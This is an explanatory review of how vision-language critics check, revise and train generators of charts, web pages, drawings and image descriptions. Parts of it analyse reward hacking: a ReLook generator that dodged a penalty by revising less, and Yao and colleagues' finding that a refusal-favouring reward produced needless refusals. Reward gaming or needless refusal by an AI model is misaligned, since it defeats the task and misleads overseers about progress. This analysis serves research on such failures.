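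Extra checks can also raise false alarms about correct answers. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a VLM correctly identified ribs on a CT scan, but checks designed for harder questions then cast doubt on this simple answer. Their method, PROVE, chooses checks to suit the question. If the question is whether something is present, PROVE rephrases it and tests whether the answer changes. For a full description, it splits the answer into claims and tests each one. For a question about a property, such as which side a lesion is on, it uses a description of the evidence that leaves out the proposed answer.

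On 8,048 test samples, PROVE separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.662 for the best earlier method. Choosing suitable checks may not explain all of the improvement, because PROVE also uses labeled medical answers to learn how much weight to give each check.

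## Revising an output with the critic's feedback

A critic's error report can go back to the generator, which uses it to write a better version. The two models then take turns:

1. The generator writes a first version from the source image.
2. If the version is code, a renderer draws it. If it is a description, a language model splits it into claims.
3. The critic compares the result with the source image and returns a score and an error report.
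4. The loop stops if the score reaches a threshold or the critic has checked a set number of versions.
5. Otherwise, the generator reads the report alongside the source image and its latest version, writes a new version, and the loop returns to step 2.

The first version of the redrawn bicycle chart has three errors, with a total severity of 7. Suppose the loop stops only when the total reaches 0. In the second version, the generator changes 60 to 40 and removes "2024", but labels the axis "Bicycles". The critic reports that the label is incomplete, the generator changes it to "Bicycles sold", and the third version scores 0.

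This worked because the critic was right every time. If it had missed the incomplete label, the loop would have stopped one version too early. The generator might also have damaged a correct chart if the critic had reported a nonexistent error in the third version.

Revision loops differ in when they stop. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, a study of loops that edit drawings, stops each loop at a perfect score or after five versions. Gui and colleagues run their web-page loop for a set number of rounds or until the model finds nothing more to improve. Liu and colleagues have the generator revise a chart if its score is below a threshold. Their published formula bases the score on the chart's total error severity divided by the highest total in the same batch. A chart with one small error could therefore pass in a batch of bad charts and fail in a batch of good ones. A fixed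 limit on total severity would avoid this.

### Revising or trying again

The generator can also produce several independent outputs for the critic to choose from, instead of revising one. This method, called best-of-N sampling, takes about as many model calls as revision. Four independent versions and four checks take eight calls, as do a first version, three revisions and four checks. The independent versions can be generated at the same time, whereas each revision has to wait for the previous check. Revision calls are also longer, because their input includes the earlier version and the critic's report. But a revision loop can stop early if the first version passes.

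Descriptions can take more calls. If the critic checks each claim separately, one round for a description with five claims takes one call to split the description into claims, five to check them and one to rewrite the text.

Sampling works only if at least one version is good. A generator that always misreads the March bar will produce four charts with the bar at 60, and the critic can only choose among them. An error report from the critic could correct the misreading. However, with sampling, a mistake in one version doesn't carry over to the others, and an incorrect report can't make a good version worse.

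The critic's errors limit both methods. In the earlier example of a weak generator that was right 20 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the outputs the critic accepted were correct. If that generator ignores the reports and tries again until the critic accepts something, the share stays at 37 percent however many rounds the loop runs. More rounds only make it more likely that the critic accepts something. The share can rise above 37 percent only if the reports make later versions more accurate than the first.

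Revising also puts correct outputs at risk. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct before a round, f the share of wrong outputs that the round fixes, and b the share of correct outputs that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − c) × f − c × b

If a round of revision fixes 20 percent of wrong outputs but makes 10 percent of correct ones wrong, a generator that starts at 20 percent accuracy gains 14 percentage points, while one that starts at 75 percent loses 2.5. A strong generator therefore needs a critic that leaves correct outputs alone.

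### Revising chart code

Liu and colleagues tested revision on ChartMimic, a benchmark in which a model writes Python code for charts. One task is to reproduce a chart, and the other is to make a new chart that has the same style and meets given requirements. The generator was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, either as released or after training with Visual-ERM's verdicts as the reward. It revised its code over three rounds, using either its own critique or Visual-ERM's. The table gives the average score on the two tasks.

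| Generator | No revision | Own critique | Visual-ERM's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69.6 | 65.7 | 77.6 |
| After training | 78.0 | 76.1 | 81.1 |

In both cases, the generator's charts got worse when it revised them using its own criticism. This is unsurprising for the released model, which did very badly at listing errors on VC-RewardBench. With such poor feedback, the generator has little to correct and can easily introduce new errors.

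Revising with Visual-ERM's critique raised the released model's score by 8.0 points, nearly as much as training did (8.4). Training takes a lot of compute once, while revision adds several model calls for every chart. Using both gave the best result, though revision raised the trained model's score much less when it reproduced charts (from 79.5 to 80.3) than when it made new ones (from 76.5 to 82.0).

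The gain on new charts is odd because a new chart isn't meant to be an exact copy, so Visual-ERM may report legitimate differences as errors. Part of the explanation may be that more programs ran. The share that ran rose from 91.5 to 94.7 percent for new charts but hardly changed for reproduced charts. If failed programs score zero, this increase could account for about half of the gain on new charts.

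A fourth round of revision didn't help. The trained generator averaged 79.2 after two rounds, 81.1 after three and 80.7 after four. The drop after the fourth round is small enough to be chance, but running it still takes more compute.

### Editing drawings with an unreliable verifier

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* examines the revision loop in much more detail, using TikZ, a language for drawing pictures in LaTeX documents. In each task, the generator receives a TikZ program and an instruction, such as removing the teeth from a drawing of a shark, and should leave the rest of the drawing unchanged. There is no picture of the correct result, so the verifier decides whether the generator followed the instruction by comparing the drawings before and after the edit, their code, or both.

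Finding the right lines to edit is hard because the code gives few clues about what it draws. Given only the code for the shark drawing, GPT-4 mistook it for an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 for a seagull.

The team used two models, Gemini-3-Flash and the weaker Qwen3-VL-30B, as both generators and verifiers. The verifier wrote feedback and gave a score from 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, models gave perfect scores too readily. The loop stopped at a score of 100 or after five rounds, including the check of the first attempt. The team ran each of 100 edits three times with every pair of generator and verifier.

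The simplest verifiers took the code, the pictures or both as input. A more elaborate one listed the properties the new drawing should have and checked each in a fresh context. Another wrote Python code to examine the picture more closely. The last combined ready-made tests for properties such as color, size and position, and used an image-segmentation model to find the objects.

Two controls tested revision without real feedback. One always told the generator that it hadn't applied the edit and should do so. The other sent only a score, based on how closely the drawing resembled versions that people had already marked as perfect.

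The loops produced 15,345 drawings, but many were identical or nearly identical, which left 3,907 to rate. Eight annotators rated these from 1 (not applied at all) to 5 (perfectly applied). Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.898, where 1 is perfect. But this figure comes from at most 10 percent of the rated drawings, because the rest had only one rating.

The table shows how well some of the verifiers recognized perfect edits. Accepting an edit counts as a positive prediction, and each row uses the threshold that gives the highest F1.

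| Verifier | Generator | Verifier sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Code and pictures | 0.712 | 0.952 | 0.815 |
| Gemini | Gemini | Pictures | 0.762 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| Gemini | Qwen | Pictures | 0.674 | 0.919 | 0.778 |
| Gemini | Qwen | Code | 0.533 | 0.937 | 0.680 |
| Qwen | Qwen | Code | 0.302 | 0.950 | 0.458 |
| Qwen | Qwen | Pictures | 0.316 | 0.783 | 0.450 |

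The best F1, 0.815, is less impressive than it looks because much of it comes from how often Gemini's edits were perfect. The verifier made of ready-made tests did best on Gemini's edits with a threshold of 0, and accepting every edit in this way gave it a precision of 0.601, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.751. The two F1 scores are not exactly comparable, since the verifiers judged somewhat different sets of drawings.

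Nearly all the verifiers were biased toward accepting edits. When Qwen checked its own edits using only the code, it accepted 95 percent of the perfect ones, but only 30 percent of the edits it accepted were perfect. In a revision loop, each false acceptance stops revision while the edit still needs work.

The elaborate verifiers were no better. On Gemini's edits, the one that wrote Python code had an F1 of 0.814, and the one that checked a list of properties had 0.775. Verifier scores also followed human ratings less closely when the generator was stronger, probably because a stronger generator makes subtler mistakes. The highest rank correlation for an ordinary verifier was 0.765 on Qwen's edits but 0.456 on Gemini's.

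### Feedback for weak generators, accurate stopping for strong ones

Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect edits out of 100. Informative feedback from Gemini raised that to between 33 and 36, and the fixed message raised it to between 28 and 30. Qwen's own feedback worked about as well as the fixed message, so it apparently added little beyond prompting another attempt.

Gemini began with about 75 perfect edits and gained only a few more from its own feedback (two according to the results section, five according to the abstract). The fixed message made its results worse. That message sends every edit back for revision, including the correct ones, which is far riskier for a generator that starts with 75 percent of its edits correct than for one that starts with 20 percent.

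Gemini did best with the control that sent only an accurate score, reaching 85 perfect edits. Qwen benefited less, finishing in the same range as with the fixed message. This control shows what nearly ideal stopping could achieve, but it can't be used on a new edit because nobody has marked which versions are perfect.

The study provides a rough comparison between written feedback and trying again. For Gemini, trying again and stopping at the right moment beat every kind of written feedback. Qwen seldom succeeded by trying again, so it needed a description of what was wrong. Each new attempt started from the previous one, so the comparison with best-of-N sampling is only approximate. The study covers only two models and one drawing language.

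### What useful feedback contains

The team also read 138 randomly chosen cases, each with an edit, the feedback on it and the next version. Feedback that led to a perfect edit had most or all of four properties. Suppose a generator should have removed a shark's teeth but removed its fins instead.

- Precise feedback identifies the exact fault. "The fins are missing" is more useful than "the shark looks wrong".
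- Guiding feedback includes the change to make, such as restoring the fins.
- Complete feedback covers every fault, so it also mentions that the teeth are still there.
- Feedback that keeps to the instruction doesn't drift into criticism of the shark's general shape. The team calls feedback that loses track of the instruction "forgetful".

These properties are also a reasonable test for an error report. Visual-ERM doesn't suggest fixes, but a description such as "Reaches 60; reaches 40 in the original" contains the correction. A report of only a "data error at the March bar" is much less helpful. The team found the properties by reading cases, not by varying the feedback, so we don't know how much each one contributes.

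Some feedback was wrong, usually because the verifier described something that wasn't in the picture or misinterpreted the instruction. Correct feedback often failed too, because generators misinterpreted it, applied only part of it, or kept their existing solution. Sometimes they made changes that had no useful effect on the picture, such as reformatting the code, adding comments or shifting the whole drawing. In most cases, the new version was no better or worse than the last, mainly because Qwen couldn't carry out the feedback.

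A program could detect some of these empty revisions by comparing the new picture with the previous one. If nothing has changed, another call to the critic is wasted, and the money is probably better spent on a fresh attempt.

### Revising web pages

*Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to build web pages. The generator works from a written request with no source image, so the critic can check whether the page meets the request and looks good, but not whether it matches a particular design.

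In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the visual problems in a screenshot of the page. A second critic uses this description and the code to recommend specific changes, which the generator makes. An evaluator scores each version's picture and code separately. After three rounds, the system keeps the version with the highest score. The whole process takes 18 model calls, including those for generating the first page and scoring every version.

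The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the weakest of three generators, on 600 requests. Scores are out of 10, and token counts are cumulative.

| Version | Average score | Gain over first version | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.24 | | 2,571 |
| After round 1 | 5.56 | 6.2% | 15,067 |
| After round 2 | 5.64 | 7.8% | 29,853 |
| After round 3 | 5.69 | 8.7% | 45,808 |
| Highest-scoring of the four | 6.17 | 17.8% | |

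The 17.8 percent gain overstates the effect of the feedback. The system chooses the best version using the same scores that appear in the results, so a lucky score counts as an improvement. Even four equally good pages would show a gain if their scores varied at random. The 8.7 percent gain after round 3 doesn't have this problem.

Choosing the best version is still worthwhile if the scores are reliable. On 200 pairs of pages, the evaluator gave the higher score to the page people preferred 69.5 percent of the time and to the other page 22.0 percent of the time, and scored the rest as ties. But choosing the best of four independent pages would bring a similar benefit, and Sansford and colleagues don't test that. They do show the critique matters, because asking the generator to improve its page without a critique raised the score by only 1.5 percent.

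When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role in the loop, its third revision scored 6.1 percent higher than its first page, and its highest-scoring version scored 10.8 percent higher. The highest-scoring version was a revision for 86 percent of the requests. If all four versions were equally good, a revision would score highest 75 percent of the time by chance, so the 86 percent figure is weaker evidence for revising than it seems.

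The first round gave the most improvement per token. For the weakest generator, it produced about 70 percent of the gain seen after round 3, using a third of the tokens. All three rounds used about 18 times as many tokens as the first page alone. They also lowered the quality of the weakest generator's code by 3.2 percent, although the code of the two stronger generators improved.

Gui and colleagues give their critic both the source design and the page generated from it. Their system first converts a Figma file into a draft page using fixed rules. A VLM, ERNIE 4.5, then criticizes and revises the draft. On 213 designs, the DINO similarity between the finished page and the design was 0.799, compared with 0.692 when ERNIE wrote the page directly. The average pixel error fell from 0.223 to 0.192.

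But the code became harder to maintain. The share of positioned elements pinned in place rose from 2.8 to 13.6 percent, which makes it harder for pages to adapt to different screens. The share of style classes with one-off values, such as a width of exactly 123 pixels, rose from 2.1 to 16.7 percent. A critic that looks for visual differences does little to discourage such shortcuts.

It isn't clear how much of the higher similarity came from the critic, because the rule-based draft may also have helped, and Gui and colleagues report no run without the critic. They did test a similar rule-based converter on its own. Its pages had a similarity of 0.622, and 58 percent of their positioned elements were pinned in place. If the system's own drafts were about as good, revision improved both figures. However, the converter's pixel error was only 0.121, so revision may also have moved elements away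 from their correct positions.

### Descriptions that lose correct details

A generator can pass a critic's check by writing less. Suppose a description correctly mentions a bench outside a bicycle shop, but the critic flags it as doubtful. The easiest revision is to delete the mention of it. A critic that checks only the claims in the text won't detect the omission, so later rounds won't restore the bench.

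These losses can accumulate over rounds. If a critic wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct claims in each round, and its mistakes in different rounds are independent, a description with 20 correct claims will lose about three of them in three rounds. A reviser that receives the image as input may keep some of them, but only if it doesn't accept every rejection the critic makes.

*Beyond Seeing* warns that a rewritten answer may keep the original hallucination, introduce another or lose useful information. Failed rewrites seem to be common in the paper's own data. While preparing training data, the team had LLaVA-1.5-7B repair answers that two other models had rejected, then had GPT-4.1-mini check the repairs. With one set of instructions, GPT-4.1-mini approved 244 of 473 repairs. With another, which included two worked examples, it approved 746 of 1,063. The failure rates were therefore about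 48 and 30 percent, though GPT-4.1-mini's judgments can be wrong.

Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, measured the loss of correct details directly. They compared their own method, REVERSE, with Woodpecker on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. Woodpecker is an earlier system that uses other models to check a finished description and then rewrites it once. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIR measures how often descriptions mention objects that aren't in the image, and coverage measures how many of the image's objects they mention.

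| Method | CHAIR | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.8 | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Woodpecker | 6.9 | 30.4% | 48.9% |
| REVERSE, default setting | 6.0 | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| REVERSE, strict setting | 4.0 | 10.2% | 26.9% |

Woodpecker removed some hallucinations but also some correct objects. It did worse with a newer generator, LLaVA-MORE. The descriptions became less complete, with coverage falling from 53.1 to 50.7 percent, and the share containing a hallucination barely changed, from 36.6 to 36.7 percent.

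### Checking while the text is being written

REVERSE has no separate critic. Wu and colleagues trained the generator itself on 1.3 million examples in which a special marker follows each important phrase. One marker means that the image supports the phrase, and the other means that it doesn't. While writing, the trained model keeps estimating the probability of the second marker. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the model goes back and tries again:

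1. It returns to the last phrase it was confident about and writes a new continuation, with more randomness on each attempt.
2. If ten attempts fail, it returns to the end of the previous sentence, in case the problem began earlier.
3. After 50 attempts in total, it gives up and delivers the text with a warning.

It can also add a hint to its own prompt that lists the doubtful phrases.

Correcting errors during generation keeps them from influencing later sentences, which checking a finished description can't do. If the model starts to write that a dog is sitting by the shop door when there is no dog, it can go back before adding the dog's color and leash. The method also avoids calls to a second model. But the developer has to retrain the generator and have access to its token probabilities, so the method won't work with a model that is available only through a typical commercial interface.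 The generator also judges its own phrases, so it may be confident about the details it has misread.

REVERSE's correction step loses some correct details too. Its special training alone raised coverage from 51.0 to 53.2 percent and lowered CHAIR from 7.8 to 7.2. Adding the checks and retries at the default setting lowered CHAIR further, to 6.0, but also reduced coverage to 52.2 percent, which is still above the original model's.

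The default threshold is 0.003, so even a 0.3 percent probability that a phrase is unsupported makes the model go back. The model went back in 63 percent of 1,004 test descriptions. Lowering the threshold to 0.0003 cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination to about a third of what it was at the default, but nearly halved coverage. A user who counted only hallucinations would prefer these descriptions, even though they leave out almost three-quarters of what they should mention.

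The same caution affects answers to questions. On the HaloQuest benchmark, the strict setting raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 10.7 to 58.8 percent on questions that the image doesn't give enough information to answer, but lowered it from 39.5 to 18.7 percent on visually difficult questions that do have an answer.

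## Using the critic's verdict to train the generator

Developers can also use the critic's verdicts to train the generator, which can then run without the critic. They first have to turn each verdict into a reward. The generator will learn whatever raises that reward, including behaviors that the critic mistakenly approves.

### From an error report to a reward

Liu and colleagues calculate the reward from Visual-ERM's error report. They add up the severities to get a total, S, and divide it by M, the highest total in the same training batch for that kind of task. They subtract the result from 1, then add 1 because the code rendered:

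r = 1 + (1 − S / M)

Code that fails to render gets 0.

Suppose the generator redraws the bicycle chart with the March bar at 60 (severity 3), no axis label (severity 2) and a slightly different shade of blue (severity 1). The severities add up to 6. If the worst chart in the batch has a total of 12, the reward is 1 + (1 − 6/12) = 1.5. A perfect copy gets 2, and the worst chart gets 1.

GRPO then compares each attempt with the others for the same image. The four rewards below have a mean of 1.125 and a standard deviation of 0.74.

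| Attempt | Total severity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 0 | 2.0 | +1.18 |
| Chart with the three errors | 6 | 1.5 | +0.51 |
| Worst chart in the batch | 12 | 1.0 | −0.17 |
| Code that crashes | None | 0 | −1.52 |

Training makes the chart with three errors more likely, even though its March bar is wrong, because it scored above the group average. Training barely discourages the worst chart, because the fourth program's crash lowered that average. If the fourth program had run and also earned 1.5, the worst chart's advantage would have been −1.41. The same reward therefore mainly trains the generator to write working code at first, and to get the details right once most programs run. Liu and colleagues saw training progress in this order.

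When every attempt in a group renders, M has no effect, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it:

A_i = (mean of the group's totals − S_i) / (standard deviation of the group's totals)

M matters when some attempts fail. Suppose an attempt at a different chart in the batch has a total severity of 60. The rewards in the table become 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0, and the chart with a total of 12 now has an advantage of +0.45. Training would reinforce a bad chart because the generator did even worse on an unrelated chart. A fixed maximum would prevent this.

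Dividing by the standard deviation also makes false alarms harmful to a good generator. If all four attempts are perfect and the critic reports a nonexistent error in one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. These values are the same whether the critic rates the error 1 or 3. However, if the critic misses an error in all four attempts, that error doesn't affect the advantages.

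### Results for charts, tables and vector graphics

Liu and colleagues trained two generators, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and VinciCoder-8B-SFT, on 11,000 images of charts, 40,000 of tables and 10,000 of SVG drawings. VinciCoder's developers had already fine-tuned it to turn images into code. The critic compares pictures, so this stage didn't need the correct code for each image. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained with rewards based on DINO similarity and, for tables, on TEDS, which compares tables as trees. The table shows average benchmark scores, where higher is better.

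| Task | Generator | Before | DINO reward | TEDS reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | | 78.0 |
| Charts | VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | | 77.5 |
| Tables | Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| SVG | Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2 | 71.0 | | 68.3 |
| SVG | VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | 86.3 | | 91.6 |

Visual-ERM was the only one of the three rewards that improved the generator in all five rows. But on Qwen's charts, it led DINO by less than two points, and much of the gain with either reward may come from more of the programs running successfully. When Qwen reproduced existing charts, the share of its programs that ran rose from 82.2 percent to 92.5 percent with Visual-ERM and 90.8 percent with DINO. If failed programs score zero, that increase would account for about 8.5 of the 11.8 points that Visual-ERM added on this task. This estimate probably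 understates the improvement in the drawings, since the programs that newly ran may have been for harder charts. Liu and colleagues don't report training on charts with a reward for successful rendering alone, so we don't know how much the generator would have improved without a critic.

The opposite test, run on tables, removed the bonus for successful rendering and used only the critic's score. The average was 79.0, compared with 79.5 with the bonus, so most of the improvement on tables came from the critic.

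On the OmniDocBench benchmark, training with the critic, Visual-ERM, improved the generator's TEDS score more than using TEDS itself as the reward. The TEDS reward raised the score only from 78.9 to 79.2, and the edit distance between the generated and correct text worsened from 23.2 to 31.6. Training with Visual-ERM raised the TEDS score to 81.4 and lowered the edit distance to 20.7.

Liu and colleagues call the TEDS result reward hacking because the reward kept rising during training while the test scores hardly improved. However, TEDS was also one of the test scores, so if the generator had just found ways to raise TEDS, its TEDS score on new tables should have risen too. It may instead have learned patterns that worked on the training tables but not on new ones. The DINO result is easier to explain, since DINO handles printed text poorly and a table is mostly text.

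On SVG drawings, the better reward depended on the generator. DINO helped Qwen more than Visual-ERM did, but it made VinciCoder worse. This may be because Qwen's drawings were still rough enough for overall resemblance to be a useful guide, while VinciCoder's remaining errors were too small to affect DINO's score much. Visual-ERM is also weakest on SVG drawings. The SVG benchmark measures visual similarity, partly with CLIP embeddings, so it may favor a generator trained on a similar score.

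A better critic seems to produce a better generator, though the evidence is limited. A version of Visual-ERM trained only on tables had an F1 of 53.6 for table errors, and the generator trained with it averaged 78.6. The full version had an F1 of 56.4, and its generator averaged 79.5.

The training didn't noticeably harm the generator's other abilities. Across five sets of questions about charts and documents, Qwen averaged 78.3 before training and between 78.1 and 78.5 afterward.

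### Learning from images without the correct code

A general-purpose VLM can also supply the reward. In *Learning Only with Images*, Chen and colleagues present RRVF ("Reasoning-Rendering-Visual-Feedback"). The generator is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the critic is the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. During training, the generator can submit code up to three times to a tool that renders it and returns the critic's description of how the result differs from the source image. The generator then gives a final answer, which the critic scores for similarity to the source. In one example, the critic's feedback led the generator to pull out a slice of a pie chart and then correct the colors, and its scores rose from 75 to 83 to 85.

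The reward has three parts:

R = 0.2 × similarity + 0.8 × format + 1.0 × tool use

The format part penalizes badly structured answers and code that doesn't run. The tool-use part is worth 1/3 for each successful submission, or the full 1 if the final similarity is above 0.95. Similarity has the smallest weight, although Chen and colleagues call it the primary part. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.08 to the reward, while one more submission adds 0.33. A generator could gain more by calling the critic again than by acting on its feedback. Similarity determines the advantages only when all the attempts have the same format and tool-use scores. GRPO then magnifies the small differences in similarity.

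The table compares the trained generator with its critic and with a copy of the generator that learned by imitating correct code. ChartMimic scores are out of 100. GPT-4o gave the Plot2Code ratings, which are out of 10.

| Model | ChartMimic programs that ran | ChartMimic score | Plot2Code programs that ran | Plot2Code rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 68.8% | 38.2 | 70.5% | 3.40 |
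| Generator trained on correct code | 69.0% | 60.2 | 49.2% | 2.47 |
| Generator trained with RRVF | 97.8% | 64.4 | 96.2% | 4.44 |
| The 72B critic | 83.8% | 47.3 | 83.3% | 5.79 |

The trained generator outperformed its critic on ChartMimic, where it had the advantage of having trained on 1,800 other images from the same benchmark. On Plot2Code, whose charts were unfamiliar, the critic still produced better charts, even though more of its programs failed.

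RRVF clearly taught the generator to write code that runs, but the evidence that it taught accurate drawing is weaker. Among Plot2Code programs that ran, the average rating fell from 4.82 before training to 4.61 afterward, and the score for matching text fell from 50.8 to 41.5. The comparison is slightly unfair to RRVF because the later averages include difficult charts on which the original generator's code had crashed. On ChartMimic, the copy trained on correct code did almost as well overall as the RRVF generator even though nearly a third of its programs failed, so its charts were probably more accurate when its code ran.

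The claim that RRVF learns only from images also needs qualifying. On charts, the generator initially made too many formatting mistakes in its tool calls to learn, so Chen and colleagues first trained it on 1,913 example dialogues from GPT-4o, which contained text and code as well as images. Web pages didn't need this step, and training on 2,000 screenshots raised the score GPT-4o gave the results from 84.2 to 91.5.

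### Ranking attempts instead of scoring them

A VLM's score for a picture can change with the wording of the prompt or from one call to the next, and GRPO can't cancel errors that differ between attempts. In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a 9-billion-parameter generator that writes web page code from screenshots. To avoid relying on separate scores, they have a VLM compare the generator's attempts in pairs.

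For each screenshot, the generator makes 16 attempts. Code that doesn't render gets a reward of −1. The pages that do render enter a tournament, in which a VLM compares two pages at a time with the target and judges which is closer to it. A page's reward is 1, plus 1 for each win and 1/2 for each tie. If the generator is revising an existing page, a version that looks worse than the original gets 0 and doesn't enter the tournament.

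Suppose there are four attempts, and one fails to render. Of the other three, the best page beats both rivals, the next beats one, and the last loses to both. Their rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and the failed attempt gets −1. These produce the same advantages as the rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0 in the severity example. However, the tournament would give the same result whether the best page was slightly better than the next one or far better, so the ranking doesn't record the size of the difference.

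The ranking can only be as good as the VLM that makes it. Yang and colleagues used GLM-4.5V, whose choices matched people's in 62 of 100 test comparisons, not much better than guessing. After they fine-tuned it on 8,500 comparisons labeled by Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement rose to 94 percent. The comparisons take about 4 of the 174 seconds in each training iteration, and generating the code takes most of the rest.

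Yang and colleagues measure success as the share of pages that a different VLM, o4-mini, scores at 80 or more out of 100. Reinforcement learning raised this share from 79.3 to 88.6 percent on the Design2Code benchmark and from 67.0 to 76.5 percent on 115 real web pages. In separate tests, a reward based on a VLM's individual scores helped less than the tournament, and a reward based on CLIP similarity made the generator worse.

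These tests don't show that ranking itself is better than individual scoring. The individual scores appear to have come from the original GLM-4.5V, whereas the tournament used the fine-tuned version. Each page's tournament reward also combined up to 15 comparisons, so random mistakes could partly cancel out, while individual scoring seems to have used only one score per page. A fairer test would use the same fine-tuned model for both rewards and average several individual scores for each page.

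Ranking also can't correct an error that all the attempts share. If all 16 attempts at a chart wrongly put the March bar at 60, the error doesn't affect which one ranks first. The top attempt may rank first because it has the best colors, and training will then reinforce its code, including the wrong value.

### Training the generator to revise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, train a generator to improve its own web pages. The generator works from a written request, so the critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, has no source image for comparison. It judges whether the page fits the request, using screenshots taken when the page loads and one and two seconds later. If any of the screenshots is invalid, the reward is zero. Otherwise,

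reward = visual score × length factor

The length factor is 1 for outputs of up to 12,000 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 14,000, which discourages repetition. During training, the share of valid renders rose from about 40 to about 80 percent. The zero reward may not explain the whole increase, since the generator was also prompted to write code that a browser could display.

The generator's revisions sometimes made a page worse, even when the critic's advice was good. Li and colleagues first tried to prevent this by penalizing every revision that scored lower than the previous version. In a clear example of reward hacking, the generator learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often, and its revisions got no better.

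Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version. If it doesn't, the generator tries again, up to ten times in each round. The scores therefore always rise from one accepted version to the next, but the quality may not. Suppose ten new versions are all as good as the current one and their scores vary at random. The chance that at least one scores higher than the current version is 10 in 11. Scoring the highest-scoring revision a second time would catch many of these lucky results, but they don't do that.

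After training, the generator can revise a page up to three times without the critic or any screenshots. Five annotators compared its pages with those of the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 100 tasks. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model's page on 50 tasks and the original model's on 20, and saw no difference on 30. This shows that the method as a whole helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the critic's scores.

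A generator may keep only part of the improvement from a critic once the critic is removed. Sansford and colleagues fine-tuned a generator to learn the improvements that their web-page critic had produced through repeated revision, and it kept about a quarter of the gain. That may still be worthwhile when each page would otherwise take 18 model calls.

### Preference pairs for descriptions

A description has no code to render, so most of these rewards don't apply to it directly. *Beyond Seeing* (November 2026) instead trains the generator on preference pairs that rank an answer rewritten using the detector's report above the faulty original.

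Because the two answers in a pair can be nearly identical, the difference between them can isolate exactly what the generator should change. A single reward for the whole description would also affect the correct sentences around the error. Pairs also require less computation, because the detector checks each answer once, before training, while GRPO requires the critic to check every new attempt throughout training. But fixed pairs become less useful as the generator changes, because they contain mistakes it may no longer make and leave out new ones.

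The quality of a pair depends on both the detector and the rewrite. If the detector misses the wrong March value, both answers will probably give 60, and training on the pair won't correct it. If the detector wrongly flags a correct value and the rewrite changes it, training will favor the error. Failed rewrites were common when the *Beyond Seeing* data was prepared. Filtering them out helps, but the filter is another VLM that can miss the same errors.

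A rewrite can also fix an error by deleting the sentence that contains it. If many preferred answers are shorter than the rejected ones, the generator may learn to say less. The detector's categories don't include omissions, so it wouldn't flag the missing details. Developers could check for this by comparing how many correct details the generator mentions before and after training.

### Reward hacking

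A generator hacks a reward when it raises the reward without getting better at the task. Training also reinforces attempts that score well only because of a flaw in the critic, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how different rewards affect this problem. In most of their experiments, Qwen3-VL models received an image and a request, and were supposed to answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. When the reward depended only on whether the model refused, and favored refusal in doubtful cases, the smallest model's reward rose during training while its answer quality fell by an average of 0.98 points on a 10-point scale. In a separate test with questions about charts, a reward for the right format rose to 4.7 times its original value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1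 times its original value.

Yao and colleagues then tested whether checking an answer against the image would help. Their basic reward for the safety task considered whether the model was right to refuse and how many words its answer shared with a reference answer. To this they added a check against a list of things visible in the image, with 19 entries on average. The bonus for mentioning them was

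e = 1.5 × √(share of the listed words that the answer mentions)

The full reward includes half of e. An answer that mentions a quarter of the listed words gains 0.375, and one that mentions them all gains 0.75. A penalty applies to words in neither the list nor the reference answer. But the bonus doesn't depend on whether the answer uses the listed words correctly. For a photograph of the bicycle shop, a model would get the same bonus for "bench" and "door" whichever side of the door it put the bench on.

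A VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, decided which of the trained models' answers counted as hacking. The table shows the percentage for each size of model.

| Parameters | Basic reward | With image keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The keyword check raised the hacking rate at every model size. The differences are small, since 2.2 percentage points on the 320-question test is only seven answers. Chance is a less likely explanation because the rate rose at every size, although the four results aren't fully independent because all the models answered the same questions.

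For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a VLM that judged whether the answer's claims fit the image. An answer gained 1 point if it fit well and lost 1 if it didn't. The hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They describe the two tests as differing only in the checker, and conclude that the reliability of the check determines whether visual evidence helps or hurts.

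That description is wrong because the task changed as well. Safety questions give a model many chances to refuse unnecessarily, which was one of the main forms of hacking, while chart questions give it few. The two settings also had different rates before either check was added, 25.5 and 10.0 percent. The keyword check might have been less harmful on charts, or the VLM less helpful on safety questions. Finding out would require running both checks on the same task.

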